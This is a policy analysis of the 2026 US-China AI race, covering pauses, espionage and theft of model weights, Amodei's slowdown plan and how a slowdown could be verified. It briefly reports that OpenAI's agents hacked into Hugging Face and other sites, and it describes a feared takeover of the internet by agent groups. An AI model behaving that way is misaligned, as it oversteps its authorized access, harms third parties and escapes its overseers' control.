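| 47 days (GPT-6.1 Astra, at most) | 26% | 35% |
| Six months | 100% | about threefold |
| One year | 200% | about tenfold |

A six-month lead is almost ten times as long as the June delay. It was therefore predictable that no Chinese developer took the lead in 2026, and that outcome is weak evidence about the effects of a longer pause. Leads between American companies are shorter, and a delay of even a few weeks may decide which of them is first.

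The table also overstates what the leaders lost, because none of these delays stopped all their work. Anthropic could still train its next model in June, OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and shelving GPT-6.1 didn't stop it from building GPT-6.2. A year-long ban on all frontier training would last longer than these delays and would also prevent companies from training other frontier models in the meantime.

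The delays of 2026 were too short to show whether competitors would mostly take advantage of a long pause or slow down too. A company can't plan and train a new frontier model in response to a rival's two-week pause, but during a year-long one it could raise money, hire the rival's researchers and win over its customers. A long pause might also lead competitors to slow down, either because they shared the leader's fears or because they had fewer new models to distill.

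OpenAI also chose when to pause and for how long. A company is most likely to stop voluntarily when stopping would set it back least, for example when it has another strong model almost ready for release, as OpenAI did in August. A government might impose a pause at a much worse time for the company. Some of the setbacks from OpenAI's pauses may also not have appeared yet, because the models Altman expected them to delay could be ones the company hasn't released.

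## What intelligence agencies know and what pushes them towards speed

A government that wants its developers to pause needs to know how far behind its rivals are and whether they are trying to catch up. For this it relies partly on intelligence agencies, which have sometimes believed there was a race when there wasn't. Agencies also want better AI for their own work, so they have an interest in how fast it arrives.

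### Rivals that had dropped out

The United States began its atomic bomb program in response to a German one. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and the physicists who pressed for an American program, many of them refugees from Europe, thought Germany might well finish first. President Roosevelt approved the work in October 1941. In June 1942, German leaders decided against an all-out effort. Their experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers. The United States was only beginning to spend heavily at that point, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of the country's GDP.

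The Allies later got better intelligence, but it changed little. In late 1944 an Allied mission found papers showing how little progress the Germans had made towards a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. No other scientist followed him, and the next year the United States used the bomb on Japan.

The fear of a "missile gap" had a better basis, because the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, more than a year before the first successful American test. That November, advisers to President Eisenhower warned of the gap in a secret study, the Gaither Report. In 1958, however, Soviet leaders chose not to build their first missile in large numbers, and by 1961 the United States knew that it was ahead by about ten to one. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in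 those years, later recalled that he and a young colleague hadn't joined the generous pension plan because neither expected to live to collect. Learning how few missiles the Soviet Union had changed his view of its aims, since a country planning a surprise attack would have built them while it had the chance.

Neither mistake seems to have created its program. Washington had made long-range missiles a top priority in 1955, so the scare enlarged and hurried work already under way. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1941. But neither program slowed when the reason for hurrying disappeared, and by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

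Agencies have also underestimated their rivals. After the Second World War, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but with the help of spies it took four years. The Soviet Union, in turn, raced against an American program that no longer existed. President Nixon ended the US biological weapons program in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat and built the largest such program in history.

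In the German and missile cases, agencies judged what the rival could do more accurately than what it had decided to do. Germany did have excellent physicists, and the Soviet Union did have a working missile. If the same holds for AI, test scores that put Chinese companies a few months behind are weak evidence of whether China's government is trying to win.

### What American agencies know about Chinese AI

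Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 caught the intelligence agencies "off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Six months later he thought they were still doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and had few sources inside its technology companies. Warner receives classified briefings, so his complaint is useful evidence of what the agencies know.

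This time the agencies had underestimated a rival that published its models for anyone to download. Analysts used to looking for secret state programs may have paid too little attention to a private company working in the open, but this is a guess.

Governments need spies to find unreleased models, hidden data centers and official plans. They don't need them to measure published models, which testing bodies such as CAISI can download. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told the same reporters that a "huge gap" remained in Americans' understanding of military and intelligence uses of DeepSeek in China.

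In 2025 the US government also knew little about American developers. Harris and Harris (2025), the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* that China might at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than Washington did, because China could spy on the company and American agencies were not free to. The June 2026 order on testing has narrowed that gap, but it barely addresses models still in training.

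### How theft shortens a lead

Agencies also try to stop foreign spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that a thief with the weights gets many of a model's abilities without paying billions of dollars to train it, and can run it without the developer's safeguards.

Theft also weakens the reason to rush. Suppose a rival working alone would stay seven months behind, but can steal each American model two months after it is finished. The Americans can then never be more than two months ahead, however fast they work. The table shows how many times longer a task the leader's AI can complete than the rival's AI, using METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

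| Pace of progress | Rival seven months behind | Rival steals each model after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Twice the current pace | 15 | 2.2 |

Doubling the pace nearly quadruples the leader's advantage if its models are safe, but raises it by only about 50% if they aren't, and the leader still bears all the danger of going faster.

The two-month delay is invented, and real theft would probably help a rival less than it does in the table. A thief still needs chips to run the model, and American labs have many more of them. Stolen weights also don't include the know-how to train the next model. But a model that is good at AI research could help supply it, so theft may become more valuable as models improve.

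The extent of theft so far is disputed. Harris and Harris wrote that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, and that anonymous sources inside the labs had told them states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. In December 2026, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* found no evidence in the latest reporting that Chinese hackers had succeeded in stealing Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

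The distillation campaigns also suggest that Chinese companies don't routinely have the weights of American models. If Moonshot and Alibaba had them, they would have had little reason to collect the models' answers through millions of exchanges. But a spy service could have stolen a model and kept it to itself, and the companies' behavior wouldn't reveal that.

### How well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models

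On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI that used a five-level scale developed by RAND. Both companies were rated level three or slightly below, a level of security that should keep out ordinary criminals but not the most capable states. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

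Other evidence makes the ratings plausible. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither fully reached level three. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself had admitted a gap in its August risk report. In 2025, most AI companies were thought to be at level two or three, so the two leaders have not moved far ahead of where the industry was then.

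Rosen wants companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access, all of which would slow research. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesman said the company had already postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers.

During a six-week delay, the length of tasks a competitor's AI can complete grows by about 30 percent at the pace METR measured. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, and the chance of avoiding one is 50 percent, the delay is worthwhile once it raises that chance above about 62 percent. This calculation covers only the lead over a foreign thief. Anthropic also loses ground to OpenAI and Google during the delay, whether or not anyone attempts a theft.

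That commercial pressure helps to explain why security lags. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris, as a guess, that the company knew spies had probably got in but expected little punishment for it, whereas its leaders would lose their power if it fell behind in the race. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the government should require more of the labs. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of tighter security, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024.

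### The arrest at OpenAI

Spies can also work from inside a company. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested a Saudi engineer on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

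Prosecutors later said that the accused OpenAI employee's computer held dozens of recordings made at the company in September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". They also alleged that he was in frequent contact with people tied to the Saudi government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. One contact was a member of the royal family who had been recruiting him for a Saudi AI project, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

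The engineer denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors have not charged him with it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes a motion in which the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. On November 24 a judge ruled that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20.

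Even if a court finds that he recorded the meetings, that alone won't show that a government sent him. Recordings of meetings would be worth less than a model's weights, though a competitor could learn from them which methods work and how far OpenAI has got. An earlier case also involved something other than a finished model. In March 2024, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking hundreds of files. He had access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centers. Within weeks of the first uploads, a young Chinese AI company had offered to make him chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*.

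### What agencies gain from better models

Hindustan Times reported that by July 2025 every American intelligence agency was using frontier models widely. Anthropic had built a version called Claude Gov that doesn't refuse to work with documents marked classified and is better at the languages intelligence agencies need. The Pentagon had just awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. British agencies had access to models that could handle top-secret material.

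One reason for this was fear of China. The Biden administration had ordered the agencies to experiment more boldly because it worried that Chinese spies and soldiers would adopt AI first. In July 2025 the Trump administration told them to compare their pace of adoption regularly with China's. Katrina Mulligan, a former intelligence official, worried that America could win the race to AGI and "lose the race on adoption". She runs government partnerships at OpenAI, which sells the models that agencies would be adopting.

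All this is evidence of pressure to use AI quickly, which is different from pressure to develop it quickly. Many agencies insisted on building their own software around the companies' chatbots, which often left them far behind the latest public models. An agency in that position would lose little from a short pause in developing frontier models.

In hacking and codebreaking, by contrast, the newest model may do something no earlier one could. Federal agencies were among the first users to regain access to Anthropic's Mythos after the June ban. On December 2 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. ProtoThema notes that some spy services may already be storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. The first service to break a code could read the messages it had stored, and any new ones until its targets changed their encryption.

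An agency could therefore gain a lot from a lead of even a few months. Some officials probably favor speed for this reason, though this is an inference. The same discoveries also threaten American secrets, which the NSA has to protect, so the agency has a reason to want them handled slowly too.

### Whether agencies are likely to exaggerate

An analyst may expect more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. If a missed threat brings *M* units of blame and a false alarm brings *F*, an analyst who wants to avoid blame will raise the alarm whenever the probability of the threat is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss brings nine times as much blame as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent, and nine out of ten alarms raised at that probability will be false.

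Warner's criticism after the release of R1 fits this pattern, since he blamed the agencies for missing something. But one senator's complaint doesn't establish a general rule, and American agencies also took heavy blame for overstating Iraq's weapons programs before the 2003 invasion. The invasion exposed that mistake, whereas an exaggerated estimate of a rival's AI might lead only to faster spending, and years could pass before anyone discovered the error.

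Secrecy makes such errors last longer. People without clearances couldn't check the missile gap figures, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Ellsberg came to think his access to secret estimates had misled him, because it made a false picture look like privileged knowledge. AI is more open than missiles were in one respect, because outside researchers can test Chinese models and contradict an alarming estimate, though they can't test a model that appears only in a classified report.

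### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force and asked the group to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. The other named leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

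"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. But his task is broader than being first, because the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the Force must also review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and propose better responses under existing law.

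At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to study the risks and planned how to carry out a voluntary accord that AI companies had signed in September. Frudd, who reported on the meeting for The Epoch Times, also quotes Clayton as saying that the arrest at OpenAI showed why winning the race is a matter of national security.

The arrest is a better argument for security than for speed. Harris and Harris, who take Chinese espionage at least as seriously as Clayton does, conclude that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". The table on theft also supports this, since most of the benefit of going faster disappears if a rival can copy the results. The government also alleges ties to Saudi Arabia, which is not among the four rivals that Clayton says have significant technical ability (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea).

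Clayton's two jobs may conflict. His agencies estimate how close China is, and he helps decide what to do about it. He has said publicly that coming second is dangerous, so he may not welcome an estimate that China isn't racing, and analysts might soften it. Nothing published shows that this has happened. Having an intelligence chief in the AI post could also help, because he can see evidence that his predecessor, the venture capitalist David Sacks, might not have known to ask for.

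### The Chinese spy chief's warning

Three weeks before Clayton's appointment, his nearest Chinese counterpart had published an article about the dangers of AI. Chen Yixin is the Minister of State Security, whose ministry both spies abroad and hunts spies at home. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists the six risks he named:

- deepfakes and automated propaganda that threaten political security
- cheaper and easier cyberattacks
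- more theft and leaking of secrets, including by Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products
- countries with an advantage in AI using "national security" to keep others from advancing
- disruption of the way society is governed
- a transformation of warfare

The six do not include loss of control. Chen sees AI mainly as something enemies can use, and he says American models have already changed cyber conflict. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage of "AI against AI", according to 聯合新聞網's *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險*. That week, Hürriyet Daily News reported that programmers in California said they had used AI to build a worm that could easily compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most important app.

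China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews and specific AI laws. He also wants more research on chips, software and the basic principles of AI. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and makes security "the baseline requirement".

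Clayton and Chen each treat the other side's progress as a danger and want their own country to build more AI in response. Chen's fourth risk suggests how Beijing sees American chip controls. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* points out that Chen wrote nothing about American AI companies' calls to slow down, which appeared at almost the same time. A Chinese official who thinks "security" is an American excuse for holding China back would have reason to distrust those calls.

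His article is still weak evidence that China has joined a race to superintelligence. It appeared in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator, for readers who would expect it to echo Xi Jinping's instructions, and much of it does. Most of the programs he supports would suit a government that wanted to use AI widely and depend less on foreign suppliers.

### A plan to disrupt rival projects

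*America's Superintelligence Project* takes the logic of espionage and sabotage furthest. Harris and Harris spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and former special forces operators. They describe how the United States might build superintelligence under government protection and how it should treat foreign competitors.

One fear is that China could overtake the United States at the last minute. When an American lab came close to superintelligence, China would notice, steal what it needed and quietly sabotage the lab. It would then give the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. Intelligence professionals interviewed about this scenario considered it a very real possibility under the conditions of 2025. If they are right, racing ahead with weak security would mostly help China.

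The proposed remedy begins with new, secure data centers and better protection against insiders. Harris and Harris also want the project to be part of an intelligence offensive "that disrupts similar projects by adversaries". American spies' findings abroad would influence which abilities the project developed, and any new ability that could gain time would be used in further operations. The published version blacks out much of the detail.

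Under MAIM, states threaten sabotage so that nobody can seize a decisive advantage. Here the United States would use sabotage while seeking a possibly permanent advantage, the kind of bid that MAIM's supporters expect a rival to attack. China would have no reason to see the operations as defensive. The operations might also slow China while leaving other projects alone. Harris and Harris do worry that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, and they want the project to test its methods of control before deciding what to build.

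Their case for urgency depends on a judgment about China's intentions. In 2025 they wrote that the race was "already on" and pointed to Chinese infrastructure plans worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars after adjusting for prices, which they said could be seen as a first move toward a national superintelligence strategy. The infrastructure could also be meant to spread ordinary AI through China's economy, and China has not since pooled its computing power as a superintelligence strategy would require. Inferring China's intentions from its abilities repeats the step that misled Americans in the 1950s.

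Private consultants wrote the plan, and the Trump administration has not adopted it as a whole. The administration's own Action Plan lets companies lead. It is unknown whether American agencies already disrupt Chinese AI projects in secret.

### When agencies urged caution

Intelligence officers don't always argue for speed. During the missile gap controversy, Army and Navy intelligence thought the Air Force was greatly overestimating the Soviet missile force. They were right, but the government sidelined their dissent. Each service had an interest in its own answer, because a large Soviet force justified more money for the Air Force, and the Army and Navy competed with it for funds. Analysts corrected the mistake when satellite photographs gave them better evidence, and a new intelligence estimate then contradicted the earlier, alarming ones.

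When the NSA warned about AI and encryption in December 2026, it joined other American officials in a statement that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. The statement showed some restraint, which suggests the agency was not only trying to cause alarm.

In Britain, some of the caution comes from engineers. Richard Carter of the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for AI research, told Hindustan Times that the technical staff at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, are naturally skeptical of new technology. He thinks spy agencies need consistent and explainable systems more than AI agents, which act on their own and can compound their errors. Some AI companies see this attitude as bureaucratic rigidity.

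In these examples, agencies or their staff corrected an estimate, toned down a warning or hesitated to use a new tool. None of them asked developers to build AI more slowly. An agency may have given that advice in a classified report, but outsiders would not know.

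## Whether the United States and China could slow down together

If American and Chinese developers slowed down at the same time, neither country would lose its position to the other. This would work only if both governments kept to the deal and no third project was close enough to overtake them. Leading figures in the AI industry called for such a slowdown in 2026. Both governments rejected it, though they agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents.

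### The July petition

On July 28, days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people had signed by that day, according to The Star's *More than 1,100 AI workers call for US to pace tech growth* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatures. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

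The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, in case AI systems began designing their successors faster than people could understand or control, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, one of the critics of mutual sabotage, told Nolan that many signers he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause.

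Some of the signers run research at their companies and could slow it themselves, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no lab thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a large group of agents could go wrong together. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

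He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can teach them a lot, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan companies would keep training models, but would take the time to make each one safe. The plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have.
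- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised similar access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

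In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed with Amodei that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked why the United States would still be in control of AI that was powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

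### How both governments responded

Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry both responded on September 14. Trump wrote that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" and that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). The same day, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" (Global Times, 2026).

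Trump's policy was slightly less hostile than his language. That month AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But Trump has never accepted a limit on the speed of development.

The Chinese government also called Amodei's proposal unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). An article in Global Times, a state newspaper, made the same charge at length. The main expert it cited, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang, said American companies were using safety to protect their closed models and make it harder for China to catch up. As evidence, the article pointed to Anthropic's Pentagon contract and its $40 million donation to a group that favors tighter chip controls.

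Amodei's words support part of this charge. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, he also wants action against distillation and limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) again combines coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls".

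### What China would be agreeing to

A simple calculation shows why China might refuse. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, with progress measured in months of work at today's pace, and that tighter chip controls would reduce China's progress by a third (an invented figure).

| What happens for one year | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
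| Nobody slows down | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Nobody slows down, chip controls tighten | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Both work at half speed | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Both work at half speed, chip controls tighten | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Only the United States works at half speed | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Neither may go beyond today's American level | 0 | 7 | 0 |

An equal slowdown keeps the American lead in capability the same size but makes it last longer, because at half speed China needs 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level. If Washington also tightens chip controls, China falls further behind even though it has accepted a limit on its own work.

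But China faces the chip controls whether or not it slows down. By this measure, it ends the year 11 months behind without a deal and nine months behind with one. Working at half speed would also take fewer chips, so the controls might hurt less. China's stronger reason to refuse is probably that if it agreed to slow down without getting relief from the controls, it would have less to offer in exchange for that relief later.

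The table's last row limits how capable models can be rather than how fast they improve. Developers could build anything up to the level of today's best model, but nothing better until safety research had caught up. This would answer China's objection, since China would draw level within seven months. But the United States would lose its whole lead, which neither Trump nor Amodei wants to give up. A deal acceptable to both countries would probably have to let the gap narrow somewhat, or ease the chip controls in return for proof of compliance.

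China would lose less from a slowdown if it mainly wants to use AI rather than build the most powerful version. Its government wants AI in 90 percent of key industrial sectors by 2030, and companies could do much of that with existing models. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and would not wait for American permission to speed up or slow down.

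Since then the United States has tightened its chip controls without offering China anything in return. The November rule on rented chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On December 4, Guo accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

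### What the presidents agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a plan for a channel through which the governments could tell each other about AI incidents, but neither limits what anyone may build. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same two results.

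The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents like these got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, on two details the governments had left open: what counts as an incident, and who answers at each end.

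In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the next round of the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to preserve human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. Bessent announced the agreement afterward, but the governments did not put it in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

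The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the United States and China had confirmed November 27 as the date for their next round of talks, after a first round in September led by Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng. As of December 5, it is not publicly clear whether the November round took place.

Even a successful round would have fallen far short of a slowdown. The consultant Paul Triolo told Forlini that the two countries hadn't yet agreed on which models to test or how. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

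Some members of Congress want the United States to act without waiting for China. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

### What inspectors would have to detect

If the two governments agreed to slow down, each would want to know whether the other's developers were secretly going faster than agreed. They would have more time to detect cheating under a slowdown than under a full stop. If American developers worked at half speed while a Chinese project secretly worked at full speed, the Chinese project would gain half a month every month and take 14 months to close a seven-month gap. If the Americans had stopped completely, it would take seven months.

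China would have no such margin, because an American project that cheated would start ahead and extend its lead from the first month. China would therefore need faster and more reliable inspections than the United States. In both cases, a secret project that automated its research might move much faster than assumed in these figures.

Large training runs are the easiest form of cheating to detect. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can photograph the power and cooling equipment at a site that size. A cluster of 750 chips, roughly the size at which the November rule requires a license, needs only about half a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary building.

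Automated AI research would be harder to detect. Amodei's November proposals include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, but this research could consist of many small experiments spread across a company's computers. From outside, a data center running them might look like one serving customers, and better algorithms would be even harder to detect.

### Tracking chips and inspecting data centers

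A few companies make nearly all the best AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes how inspectors could learn what the chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights then in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the recorded training had produced those weights.

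Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If an illegal run used 1 percent of the registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This is true whether the country has 100,000 chips or several million.

Random checks can't find chips that are missing from the register. Huang told a congressional hearing on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers are also moving to Chinese chips. A News reports that Alibaba is training its next generation of Qwen on chips it designed itself. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories to count such chips. American export controls make a future slowdown harder to verify by pushing China toward chips that outsiders can't easily track.

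People inside a lab could see much of what satellites and chip records miss. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators can watch a company train unreleased models and see how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

American evaluators at an American company wouldn't satisfy China, however, and neither country would be eager to let the other's inspectors into its best labs. Anthropic, which kept evidence out of METR's published study, would presumably withhold more from a team that reported to Beijing. A neutral team could limit its reports to whether a lab was following the rules, but both governments would have to trust that team.

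*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and colleagues, described six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. According to the paper, these could together eventually let states verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but many of the necessary technologies had not yet been built or rigorously tested. A year later, the people who signed the July petition wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

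A deal that relied on methods already in use could include satellite surveillance, evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. These might be enough to expose a huge secret data center, but they would be much less reliable for detecting a medium-sized project using smuggled or unregistered chips.

### Spies as inspectors

Intelligence agencies that spy on foreign AI projects for advantage could also check whether the other country was keeping to an agreement to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union verified the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 in a similar way, using "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. An agency doesn't need the other country's permission for this kind of monitoring, and can look for sites that a government never declared.

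The Biological Weapons Convention, another agreement of the same year, showed the danger of having no checks. It had no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons program after signing it.

Spying inside an AI lab to verify a slowdown can easily turn into theft, unlike photographing a missile base. Companies that tighten security against theft will also block this kind of check, and no government is likely to promise not to interfere with spies in its labs. An agency that discovers cheating may hesitate to prove it in public because the evidence could expose its source.

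Agencies are therefore better suited to looking for hidden data centers and chip shipments than to measuring progress inside a known lab. If an agency found a suspicious site, inspectors could ask to visit it, and the host government would have to let them in or explain its refusal. The United States would also need better intelligence on Chinese companies than Senator Warner thought it had in 2025.

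### Third countries and published models

A deal between the United States and China wouldn't bind anyone else. If both countries worked at half speed for two years, a third project working at full speed would gain 12 months on them. It could overtake the leader if it had started less than a year behind. Those two years would give safety researchers only one extra year, the low end of what Amodei wants. A longer slowdown would give them more time, but it would need more protection against third parties.

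For now, a third country would be held back by its need for advanced chips. The United States and China could therefore make a joint slowdown last longer by refusing chips to projects that didn't take part. China would then be helping to enforce the kind of export control it now condemns, although it would no longer be the target.

The alternative is to bring more countries into the agreement. China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A wider agreement would include possible third competitors, but many more governments would have to agree to it.

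A slowdown in the United States and China would hold back future open-weight models, since developers in those countries make most of the best ones. But nobody can recall the capable models that people have already downloaded, and users can remove their safeguards, add tools and keep improving them during a pause.

The two governments could agree not to let developers publish the most dangerous models. This would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese developers rely more on publishing, and Xiang already sees American talk of safety as a way to favor closed models. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But Beijing has itself proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and are capable of hacking. Depending on their wording, these controls could cover some published models, since anyone abroad can download them.

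Preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists may be easier to agree on than a general slowdown, because it doesn't require either country to accept its present place in the race. Chen expected Trump and Xi to explore principles against attacks by such groups on the financial system or critical infrastructure. If a small group used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American banks, Beijing could use the incident channel to deny involvement and offer help before Washington decided how to respond.
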